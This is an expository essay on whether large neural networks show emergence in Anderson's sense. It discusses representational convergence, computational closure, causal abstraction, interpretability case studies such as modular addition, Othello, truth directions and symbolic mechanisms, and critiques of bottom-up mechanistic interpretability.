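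In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the test with 1,024 pictures and captions and 204 pairs of models, and found that larger models can score higher by chance. One common measure, linear CKA, compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once. For two networks of width $d$ whose activations on $n$ inputs are unrelated random numbers, it gives about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 at a width of 256 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. Depth adds a second bias, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. That match is the highest of 144 scores for two 12-layer models and of 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

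To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures, repeated the whole procedure many times, and counted only similarity beyond what shuffling produced. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' performance dropped from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many are the same. Chance agreement on this measure is only about 1 per cent at any width, and its correlation with performance stayed near 0.85 after the correction. The distances between neighbours still differed across models, so Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which things are close to which.

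*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that these measures differ in both their scale and what they compare. One compares relations within small neighbourhoods, while the other compares distances across the whole set. The paper therefore examines relations and distances separately at both scales.

Some convergence is real, but it is not a universality class, because no exponent describes it and no coarse-graining shows why the differences between models should disappear. Gröger and colleagues regard why neighbourhoods converge as the main open question.

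### Do networks look alike because their data do?

One obvious answer is that the models learn from the same world. A picture of a dog on a beach and its caption both come from one scene, so models trained on images and on text could learn similar representations without any general law of learning. Shuffling the captions can't rule this out, because it removes the shared scene along with everything else that links the two models. Simon and colleagues likewise think that universal representations may come from universal structure in data. Images and sounds have similar power-law statistics, and both images and text are built from smaller parts. Besides the renormalization group, they suggest convergent evolution as an analogy, in which unrelated species evolve similar solutions to similar problems.

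The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from changing the data while keeping the architecture fixed. When Barkeshli and colleagues replaced token pairs with text, the parameter exponent halved. But data can't be the whole explanation, because the transformers' loss followed power laws that were absent from the random walks. Architecture seems to matter little in some cases where the data stay the same. Simon and colleagues report that image generators of different designs, trained on the same pictures, turn the same random noise into nearly identical images.

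The two explanations also overlap. Under universality, most details of a network disappear with coarse-graining, and the data explanation identifies what remains. In the theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues, for example, $a$ and $b$ survive the coarse-graining, and both depend on the data. Unlike iron and carbon dioxide, most networks that researchers compare have a common source from which they could get the same exponent. The exponent for the amount of data stays between 0.46 and 0.55 on data ranging from token pairs to real text, but it may not be a constant for all language models, because all of that data derives from a single collection of web pages, and on random walks the exponent was about 0.7.

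## Testing whether a higher-level description stands on its own

The third of the four questions above is whether a coarse description of a single network predicts well without the finer details. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) take this independence from finer details to be what Anderson meant by "different". They argue that any claim of emergence needs, at a minimum, an effective theory whose variables "screen off" the microscopic details. For language models, they want evidence of such variables inside the network as well as good performance on tasks.

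### Merging two states

Suppose a system is a Markov chain: it moves at random between three states, A1, A2 and B, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer who cannot tell A1 from A2 records only "A" or "B". If A1 and A2 both lead to B with probability 0.2, the chance of moving from A to B is always 0.2, and knowing whether the system is in A1 or A2 would not help the observer predict whether A or B comes next.

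Now suppose the system moves to B with probability 0.1 per step from A1 and 0.3 from A2, and otherwise stays where it is. If it starts in A1 or A2 with equal chance, it moves to B on the first step with probability 0.2. After ten steps without a move, that probability is down to 0.115, because a system that has stayed in A that long is probably in A1. The merged description is no longer enough to predict the next step, because the observer also has to remember how long the system has been in A.

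In a third version, the probabilities are still 0.1 and 0.3, but whenever the system enters A or remains there, it is equally likely to land in A1 or A2. The observer's record again follows a fixed rule, with probability 0.2 at every step. But someone who can see that the system is in A1 knows the probability is 0.1. A description can thus have its own rule even though finer details would improve its predictions.

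### Computational closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, turn these distinctions into definitions. Let $X$ be the detailed process and $Z$ a summary of it. The summary has informational closure if

$$I(\text{past of } Z;\ \text{future of } Z) = I(\text{past of } X;\ \text{future of } Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Only the first of the three chains passes this test.

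Computational closure is a weaker condition. A process's causal states are groups of all past histories that lead to the same forecast. These states and the transitions between them form the simplest machine that reproduces the process. A summary is computationally closed if merging states in the machine for $X$ gives the machine for $Z$. The third chain passes because merging A1 and A2 produces the observer's two-state machine. Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure implies computational closure for any summary of the system's present state. They also prove that informational closure is equivalent to causal closure, which requires the summary to reflect every difference in the detailed past that affects the summary's future. They compare such a level to software, since a program that adds two numbers gives the same answer whatever the individual electrons in the computer do.

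One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one randomly chosen molecule may change chambers. If 30 of the 40 molecules are on the left, the chosen molecule is on the left with probability 0.75, whichever of the roughly 850 million possible arrangements the gas is in. Knowing how many molecules are on each side is therefore as useful for predicting later counts as knowing which chamber each molecule is in.

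The mean-field magnet also passes, because every spin responds to the same average, but a magnet whose spins interact only with their neighbours does not. In a ring of four spins, the arrangements ↑↑↓↓ and ↑↓↑↓ both have zero magnetization, but spins flip more readily in the second, where every spin points opposite to its neighbours, so magnetization alone does not determine how the system will change. Exact closure is stricter than what physicists usually require of an effective theory, which only has to predict approximately.

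For a Hopfield network, Rosas and colleagues use the overlaps with all the stored patterns as the summary. The input to each unit depends only on these overlaps, so with fifty patterns and a thousand units, fifty overlaps can replace a thousand unit states. Their proof requires all units to update at once. In Hopfield's own version, only some units update at each step and the rest keep their old values, so with three or more patterns the overlaps generally no longer determine the probabilities for the next step.

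A description can be closed without being useful. If it assigns the same label to every state, the next label is always predictable. In one of the cellular automata that Rosas and colleagues study, whether the number of 1s is odd or even never changes, but knowing it gives only one bit of information about a row of any length. The theory also assumes discrete states and statistics that do not change over time, and Rosas and colleagues concede that estimating the causal states of large systems is difficult. McKenzie treats closure as the mark of a well-defined level, but nobody has a practical way to check it fully for a language model.

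### Causal emergence

In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed that a higher level can have stronger causal relations than the level below it. They measure this with effective information, which is the mutual information between a system's starting state and its state one step later, when the system is started in each of its possible states equally often. If the coarse description scores higher than the detailed one, they call this causal emergence.

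It occurs even in a three-state chain. Suppose A1 and A2 each move to B with probability 0.2, and to A1 and A2 with probability 0.4 each, while B stays at B with probability 0.8 and moves to A1 and A2 with probability 0.1 each.

| States in the description | How often each one is set | Information about the next state |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.249 bits |
| A, B | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.278 bits |
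| A1, A2, B | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.278 bits |

The merged description carries more information than the detailed one when we set the states within each description equally often. But the last row shows that this advantage disappears if we also put the system in B half the time when using the detailed description. In general, a summary can never carry more information than the details it summarizes under the same conditions.

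In a related criticism, Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee argued in 2022 that the rule of setting all states equally often does not come from the system under study, and that an instruction such as "set the system to A" is ambiguous because it does not specify A1 or A2. Hoel and Renzo Comolatti replied to such doubts about the measure by finding causal emergence with many other measures of causation. In a 2025 revision, Hoel assigns each level a share of the system's causal workings instead of looking for a single winning level. Anderson's argument requires only that the higher level have laws that work, not that it win out over the other levels.

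### Causal abstraction

Experimenters can set any activation in a neural network to any value, which nobody can do with the molecules of a gas. In 2021 Atticus Geiger and colleagues used this control to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and we hypothesize that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. Correct answers do not confirm this, because the network might add $b$ and $c$ first. To test the hypothesis, we can run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 7), and copy the activations that are supposed to hold $S$ from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be $9 + 3 = 12$. If the activations hold $b + c$ instead, it will be $1 + 12 = 13$. The share of such swaps for which the algorithm predicts the network's output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.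 If the algorithm predicts the output for every possible swap, it is a causal abstraction of the network. Causal abstraction adds interventions to Carroll and Parola's condition that running and summarizing can be done in either order.

To perform the swap, researchers need a map that identifies which part of the activations holds $S$. Variables are usually spread over many units, so Geiger's group later trained a rotation to find suitable directions. A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps.

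Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under reasonable assumptions, arbitrarily powerful maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. In the simplest case, every input produces different activations, so a powerful enough map can identify the input from its activations and look up what the algorithm would have computed. The map then performs the algorithm's computation instead of the network. Their maps achieved perfect accuracy even on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988, when he argued that with a suitable interpretation even a rock implements every finite automaton.

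Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but it assumes that networks encode their variables linearly. A network that computed $S$ but encoded it in some other way would fail the test. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity a map may have in exchange for better accuracy. In 2025 Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argued that questions about which computation a system implements are best approached through generalization and prediction. A lookup table gives no output for inputs that are not in it, so researchers can fit the map on some inputs and test it on others. They can also try the same map on an untrained network, and if it works equally well there, its success is little evidence about what training produced. These checks make the test more informative, but they do not determine how complex a map may be.

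### Modular addition

Researchers know the algorithm of one small network almost completely. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches 113 or more, so 100 plus 50 gives 37.

The network treats numbers as angles on dials. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $2\pi k a/113$, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. It combines these with the values for $b$ to get the sine and cosine for $a + b$. Each candidate answer $c$ then receives a score of roughly

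$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

The network uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine is 1 for the correct answer, so the score is 5 with equal weights. An answer that is off by one scores about $-2$.

In the merging example, each sum comes from 113 of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. Once the network has the angles for $a + b$, it no longer matters which pair they came from. Nanda and colleagues found that the formula accounts for about 95 per cent of the variance in the output scores. When they removed everything outside the five frequencies, performance on new examples improved, so what the formula omits does little to help with the task.

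During training, the network first memorized its examples and only much later, and rather suddenly, began to answer new ones correctly. The mechanism that uses the angles had been growing gradually before this sudden improvement, and accuracy on new examples rose as weight decay removed the memorized answers. The task also does not determine which mechanism a network learns. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on modular addition combine the angles in a different way, which they called the "pizza" algorithm.

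### Othello

In the board game Othello, players place discs on 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on about 20 million lists of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal about once in 10,000 predictions. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's activations as input, to tell whether each square was empty, black or white.

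A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so they also changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. If the network uses its board representation, it should now predict the legal moves for the altered board. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. The method worked even for boards no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

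Li's probes were non-linear, which makes them more vulnerable to Sutter's objection. Nanda and colleagues later showed that linear probes work if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

A 2024 post, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, examined how the network works out the board and found many units that follow local rules. One such rule might be that a particular disc has flipped if someone has just played on a certain square and certain neighbours are occupied. The post tentatively concludes that the network adds up many independent rules of this kind and has no single compact procedure for updating the board.

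These two accounts are compatible, because one describes what the network represents and the other describes how it computes that representation. But the board account fails if two games reach the same position and the network predicts different legal moves for them, just as merging two states fails if they lead to B with different probabilities. Keyon Vafa and colleagues compared such pairs of games in 2024. A network trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games, which cover far fewer of the possible positions, did much worse. For the first network, once the board is known, most of the game's history makes no further difference to the predictions. The local rules are still needed to explain which unusual positions cause errors.

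### A workspace in a language model

No one can write down the correct intermediate steps for everything a language model does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) propose a higher-level account of just part of a model's processing. They studied Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, in which the brain's many specialized processes share a small amount of information through a common workspace.

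To find something similar in a language model, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a small change to the activations in a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce each token, now or later in the text. They average these effects over 1,000 texts, which gives one direction in the activations for each token. At any moment, about 25 of these directions are noticeably active. They use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that such small combinations of directions can describe. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

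Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced this direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Swapping the animal took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the "ant" direction did not simply contain a 6. They also used the same swap for several questions. For instance, replacing "France" with "China" should change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent together.

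| Swap | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| Intermediate concept in two-step questions | 70% |
| One concept across different questions | 76 of 192 (40%) |
| The same at double strength | 101 of 192 (53%) |
| Only the J-space part of a concept | 61% |
| Only the rest of the concept | 28% |
| Only the rest, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The last three rows directly test screening off. Gurnee and colleagues located each intermediate concept by a separate method and split its representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance but most of the effect on the answer. The remainder also had some effect, but this effect nearly vanished when they kept the concept's J-space activity at its original value. For these questions, the J-space therefore screens off most of the other information about the intermediate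 concept. It does not predict every answer, since 39 per cent of the swaps in the J-space failed. In the test with different questions, failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly active, as with number words.

Unlike the maps in Sutter's proof, these directions come from a fixed formula that does not depend on the proposed reasoning steps. This makes it much harder to fit an arbitrary algorithm, but the method can miss concepts that have no single-token name.

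The account covers only some of the model's behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, they removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position across a wide band of layers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Someone who knew only the contents of the J-space could predict many reasoning errors but not how the model writes a sentence.

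*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from outside researchers whom Anthropic invited to comment. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, see many parallels. But they point out that the brain sustains its workspace through recurrent activity, which is largely absent from the model, and that the J-space has no dedicated units. Nanda reports that he replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. He is persuaded that models store intermediate results in some such space, but he is less sure of the finer details and takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain.

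Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space matters when a model has to pass an intermediate result to whichever process the context requires, but not when a task is routine. They cannot tell in advance which kind a given task will be.

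## Abstract representations and model size

Anderson's title is a claim about growth, so it is useful to compare models of different sizes. Finding a workspace in one large model does not show that smaller models lack one. Several groups have asked whether larger language models have more abstract representations. An abstract representation responds to a property that many inputs share, such as being true, however the inputs are worded.

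### Absent, weaker or unused

A large model might have a feature that responds to French text. A small model might have no such feature, so that nothing in its activations separates French from other languages. It might have a weaker one that responds to common French words but misses rare ones. Or it might have an equally good feature that no later layer uses.

These cases mean different things for Anderson's argument. If a representation is absent below some size, larger models contain something new. If it is present but weaker in smaller models, larger models only encode the same thing better. If smaller models contain it but don't use it, the new part in larger models is the connection that uses it.

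One measurement is not enough to tell the cases apart. A linear probe can miss a non-linear encoding, and, as with Othello, a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information.

### True and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They gave each model simple statements, such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", recorded its activations at the full stop, and plotted these activations along the two directions in which they varied most. Each plot uses two directions whatever the model's width, so wider models get no advantage from their extra dimensions.

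Marks and Tegmark compared how three language models of different sizes represent statements about numbers. In the smallest model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the middle one, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the largest, both kinds separated in a common direction. Marks and Tegmark conclude that models develop increasingly general abstractions as they grow.

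This looks like a change of kind, but it could come from a gradual shift in strength. Suppose a model has one direction for truth, with strength $a$, and another for whether the first number is the larger, with strength $b$. For "larger than" statements, the two properties always agree. For "smaller than" statements, they always disagree. True and false statements therefore separate along $(a, b)$ in one set and along $(a, -b)$ in the other, and the angle $\theta$ between these directions satisfies

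$$\cos\theta = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

If truth is a third as strong as the comparison, the angle is 143 degrees, so the directions are nearly opposite. If the two are equally strong, it is 90 degrees, and if truth is three times as strong, it is 37 degrees. Both features are present in all three cases. Marks and Tegmark also attribute the plots to features that differ in prominence, and they see a similar progression across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. Statements about cities and their negations separate in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally in a common direction in late layers.

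Probes give further evidence that the middle model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark tested their probes on topics other than the ones used to fit them, because success on the fitting statements would be weak evidence. A linear probe can usually match any labels, even random ones, when each activation contains more numbers than there are statements. There are 1,980 "larger than" statements, while each activation contains 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. In both larger models, probes fitted to number comparisons correctly classified more than 95 per cent of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. On average, probes transferred better between topics in larger models.

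The plausibility of the text alone doesn't explain the probes' results. For plain statements about cities, truth correlates strongly (0.85) with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigns to the text. But for negated ones the correlation is $-0.63$, because the model predicts "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes to text that had nothing to do with facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. On some sets of statements, these probes did worse than chance.

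To test whether the models use the truth direction, Marks and Tegmark added it to the activations for false statements about Spanish words, subtracted it for true ones, and asked the model to label each statement. A score of 0 means that the change had no effect, and 1 means that the model treated a false statement as confidently as a genuinely true one, or the reverse. They intervened on the two larger models and found the direction in several ways, including these:

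| How they found the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

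Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates true statements from false ones, which can tilt the direction away from truth to avoid interference from another feature. The difference of averages is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. With logistic regression alone, one would conclude that the 13-billion-parameter model encodes truth but hardly uses it. The difference of averages shows about as much use in that model as in the larger one, so the apparent gap between them came from the method.

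A truth direction can form even in a small network. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, produced one in a toy transformer with a single layer. In their training data, true statements tend to occur with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, so a model can predict the next statement better if it represents whether the first is true. The toy model memorized individual facts within a few steps but took much longer to separate true from false. If training had stopped early, the model would have had no truth direction, even though it was large enough to form one.

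### Maps and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for continuous quantities in models' activations. They ran the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines through the three Llama-2 models and six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used linear probes to predict each place's coordinates, or the date of each figure, artwork or headline, from the activations at the end of its name.

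Accuracy on names the probe had not seen rose with model size in both families. Non-linear probes did little better than linear ones, so the smaller models did not contain an equally good map in non-linear form.

| Measurement | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance predicted, places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Variance predicted, places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
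| Variance predicted, dates of headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |
| Error, places worldwide | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.071 |
| Error, places in a country left out of the fitting | 0.170 | 0.156 | 0.164 |

The error in the last two rows is the share of places whose predicted position is closer to the target's true position than the target's own predicted position is. Guessing at random would give 0.5. If a model represented only which country a place is in, the probe could still build a world map by attaching coordinates to each country. The last row controls for this by leaving out whole countries. The error then more than doubled but stayed far below chance. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to other places but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the models encode geography in their own coordinates.

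On this stricter test, a model ten times as large did hardly any better. Size helped more in the tests on time. With a whole year left out, the error for headlines fell from 0.264 in the smallest model to 0.200 in the largest.

Larger models also learn more facts, which can make a map look better without changing how the model represents places. Suppose a probe exactly locates every place whose location the model has learned and puts all the others at the average position. If the two groups are equally spread out, the share of variance the probe predicts equals the share of places the model has learned. The improvement for New York City could then mean that the large model has learned 36 per cent of these places and the small one 22 per cent. Real probes don't separate places this cleanly, but the largest relative gain did come on this set, which contains many obscure schools, bridges and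 churches. Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that wider models improve mainly on hard examples.

Wider models also give a probe more directions to use. Testing on new names guards against memorization, but a useful combination is still more likely to exist among twice as many directions. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also fitted probes to only the few directions in which the activations vary most, which reduced the number of fitted values by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A few directions were enough to put places and dates in roughly the right order, but exact positions required more. Using the same number of directions for every model size makes comparisons fairer, as does testing the probe on an untrained network of the same width.

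Training data may matter more than size here. The largest Pythia model is nearly as large as the smallest Llama-2 model, yet its representations were clearly worse. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on about 300 billion.

### Features that languages share

A model could learn the concept "small" separately in English, French and Chinese, or it could have one feature for all three. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared the features that are active on translations of the same text, and reported that languages share more features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. With only two models to compare, the difference could be due to training or general ability rather than size. The comparison also depends on the feature dictionary, the list of features that researchers extract from a model's activations.

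A longer dictionary can split one general feature into several specific ones. Suppose an English text and its French translation each activate 100 features and have 40 in common, so the overlap is 40 out of 160, or 25 per cent. If a longer dictionary replaces 20 of the shared features with separate English and French versions, the overlap falls to 20 out of 180, or 11 per cent, although the model has not changed. Comparing models therefore requires dictionaries that divide the activations equally finely, and giving both dictionaries the same length does not guarantee this.

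Counting individual neurons avoids the problem. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) summarizes research on neurons that respond to more than one language. The proportion of these neurons rises with each generation of models. Switching them off also damages performance more than switching off single-language neurons, and the gap grows with each generation, so the models use the shared neurons. According to the survey, this trend follows model development more closely than parameter count. Newer generations also differ in their data and training, so the trend cannot be attributed to size.

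### Symbols for abstract rules

Some tasks have a known abstract solution. For example, the sequence "dog sun dog, tree cup tree, pen hat" should continue with "pen", because each group follows the pattern ABA. The words are arbitrary, so knowing which words usually go together does not help.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models from four families on this task. They describe a mechanism with three stages. Attention heads in early layers replace each word by its role, A or B. Heads in middle layers predict the next role from the sequence of roles so far. Heads in later layers look up the word that currently has that role.

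To find the early heads, they compared the sequence above with "sun dog dog, cup tree tree, hat pen". The pattern is now ABB, but each group of three ends in the same word as before and the correct answer is still "pen". They copied each head's activations at the last word of each complete group from the second sequence into the first. This would change nothing if the head carried only the word itself, but should push the answer from "pen" toward "hat" if it carried the word's role. They counted a head only if its effect exceeded what chance would produce anywhere in the model, so the test is stricter for larger models. If the heads' scores were independent and normally distributed, one of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads would need a score about 3.4 standard deviations above zero, and one of Llama-3.1 70B's 5,120 heads about 4.3.

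| Family | Parameters | Accuracy with ten examples | All three kinds of head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million to 1.5 billion | Low | No robust evidence |
| Gemma-2 | 2 to 27 billion | Nearly perfect | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 to 72 billion | Nearly perfect | Yes |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 and 70 billion | Nearly perfect | Yes |

In Llama-3.1 70B, removing the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly destroyed performance, while removing low-scoring heads from the same layers did little until almost all were gone. So the model uses the mechanism. The heads' outputs also carry some information about the words, so their roles are not perfectly abstract. But a decoder fitted on one set of words identified the pattern in entirely different words more than 98 per cent of the time.

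The best evidence that the mechanism is absent below some model size is that it is missing in GPT-2, but the comparison is weak. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2 about 2 billion, so the boundary falls between models of nearly the same size that were released five years apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of training data could be responsible. Their conference slides say more mildly that symbol abstraction heads, their name for the early heads, "rarely emerged" in GPT-2. Every model above the boundary had the same three kinds of head, across a 36-fold range of size.

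In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on a similar task, using the settings of GPT-2 Small and varying only the data. After training, they swapped the average activations for roles A and B at one position. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the model then gives the answer required by the opposite rule.

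| What they varied | Flip rate with less varied data | Flip rate with more varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | Near 0% (200) | 100% (100,000) |
| Number of different tokens | 0% (50), 5% (100) | Close to 100% (500 or more) |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |
| Share of tokens that always have the same role | Near 0% (all) | 98% (none) |

A network of GPT-2 Small's size can therefore develop the early part of the mechanism, so size alone cannot explain why GPT-2 lacks robust symbol abstraction heads. For the later part, these networks rotated the activations for the two candidate words instead of using the second and third kinds of head. The architecture mattered surprisingly little. Transformers without some of their usual features had flip rates of about 90 to 100 per cent, and even plain networks without attention showed the same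 signs of symbolic processing. Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, likewise report that a two-layer model can learn an abstract template.

Li and Webb also separated the mechanism from accuracy, which most comparisons across sizes cannot do. With 200 examples, the networks failed on new sequences, so a low flip rate is unsurprising. But when every token always had the same role, accuracy on new sequences of the same kind was nearly perfect and the flip rate was still close to zero. These networks had learned which tokens belong to which role. When Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time, they failed if trained with only 100 tokens, whereas networks with larger vocabularies passed.

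Training time also mattered. Li and Webb measured the flip rate when a network first reached 95 per cent accuracy. In networks with 50 or 100 tokens, the rate rose sharply long after they had learned the task. A mechanism that seems absent when a network first learns a task may therefore appear later in training. The sharpness of the rise is less informative, because the flip rate, like Hong and Hong's generated text, shows only completed changes of answer.

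Tests of other skills also suggest that model size plays a limited role. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 paper, examined how a language model tracks its position in a line of text to predict the line break. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an informal reproduction, ran the same comparison on GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and found that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

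### Weight spectra in image networks

Image networks may offer an example of a law changing form. Krakauer and colleagues describe work in preparation by Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard on double descent, in which a network's error on new data can fall, rise, then fall again as the network grows. Krakauer and colleagues do not count double descent itself as emergence, because ordinary linear regression can also produce it.

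Guth and Ménard studied how the weights of a convolutional network, a standard design for images, vary in different directions. The variances, ranked by size, form a spectrum. They found that this spectrum changes from an exponential to a power law, which is scale-free, at the peak of the error.

In an exponential spectrum that falls by a factor of $e$ every ten directions, the hundredth direction has about 8,000 times less variance than the tenth. In a spectrum proportional to $1/k$, where $k$ is the rank, it has ten times less. A network with the exponential spectrum in effect uses a few dozen directions, while one with the $1/k$ spectrum has no natural cutoff. Strengthening an existing encoding would normally leave the form of the spectrum unchanged, so a change of form is better evidence of reorganization than a rising probe score.

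Krakauer and colleagues find the result persuasive. It still needs a published account, ideally with several datasets, because an exponential and a power law can be hard to tell apart over a short range. The control parameter may also be the ratio of network size to the amount of training data, as in the committee machine, rather than size alone. The peak in double descent usually comes where the network is just large enough to fit its training data, so adding data moves the peak to a larger network size.

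### New organization at a fixed size

Li and Webb's networks are the clearest example of a new kind of organization in this research. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 100 million ordered pairs of different tokens, and the network handles all of them with two roles. This description is new and much shorter, and the network also uses it to produce its answers. A network that reaches the same accuracy by memorizing which tokens belong to which role is organized differently. However, the networks were all the same size, and the change came from more varied data or longer training.

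None of the comparisons between language models shows that greater size by itself produces such a change. Better encoding of the same kind is enough to explain the results for truth and geography. The models compared on shared languages and abstract rules also differ in data and training. To isolate size, researchers would have to train a family of models on the same text for the same number of steps, and compare them on facts and tasks that every size handles equally well. The Pythia models nearly meet the first requirement.

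A magnet's transition sharpens as the magnet grows. To test whether Anderson's mechanism applies similarly to neural networks, researchers could repeat Li and Webb's training at several widths, using a smoother measure than the flip rate, and check whether the symbolic mechanism appears over a narrower range of vocabulary sizes in wider networks.

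## The argument from failed reconstruction against bottom-up interpretability

Researchers have found truth directions, board maps and symbolic mechanisms inside language models, but each finding covers a small part of a model. Many people who do mechanistic interpretability hope that such findings will add up to an explanation of the whole. Some critics think they never will, and cite Anderson in support. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

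1. A large neural network is a complex system, with a huge number of parts that interact in weak and nonlinear ways.
2. Nobody can rebuild the behaviour of a complex system from a description of its parts.
3. Mechanistic interpretability describes parts, such as neurons and circuits, and tries to assemble an explanation from them.
4. It will therefore fail to explain large networks, and researchers should start from higher-level representations.

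### The case for starting at the top

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, start from a disagreement in neuroscience over whether cognition comes from connections between individual neurons (the "Sherringtonian" view) or from patterns of activity across populations of neurons (the "Hopfieldian" view, which is unrelated to Hopfield networks). They class mechanistic interpretability as Sherringtonian, and think that view explains simple mechanisms well but complex ones poorly. They cite "More is Different" for the idea that complex phenomena also need to be studied from the top down, using units of analysis suited to them.

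They grant that one could in principle derive human psychology from neurotransmitters, or understand a computer program from its lowest-level instructions, but doubt that doing so would be useful. They write that representation engineering is not applied mechanistic interpretability, just as biology is not applied chemistry. They still want research at both levels, with "staircases" between them.

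Dan Hendrycks, who also worked on that paper, and Laura Hiscott go further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They point out that meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the air, and that few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. They add that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might fill a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Compression by a factor of about a billion, they argue, loses the long tail of unusual cases, which is often where the risks are.

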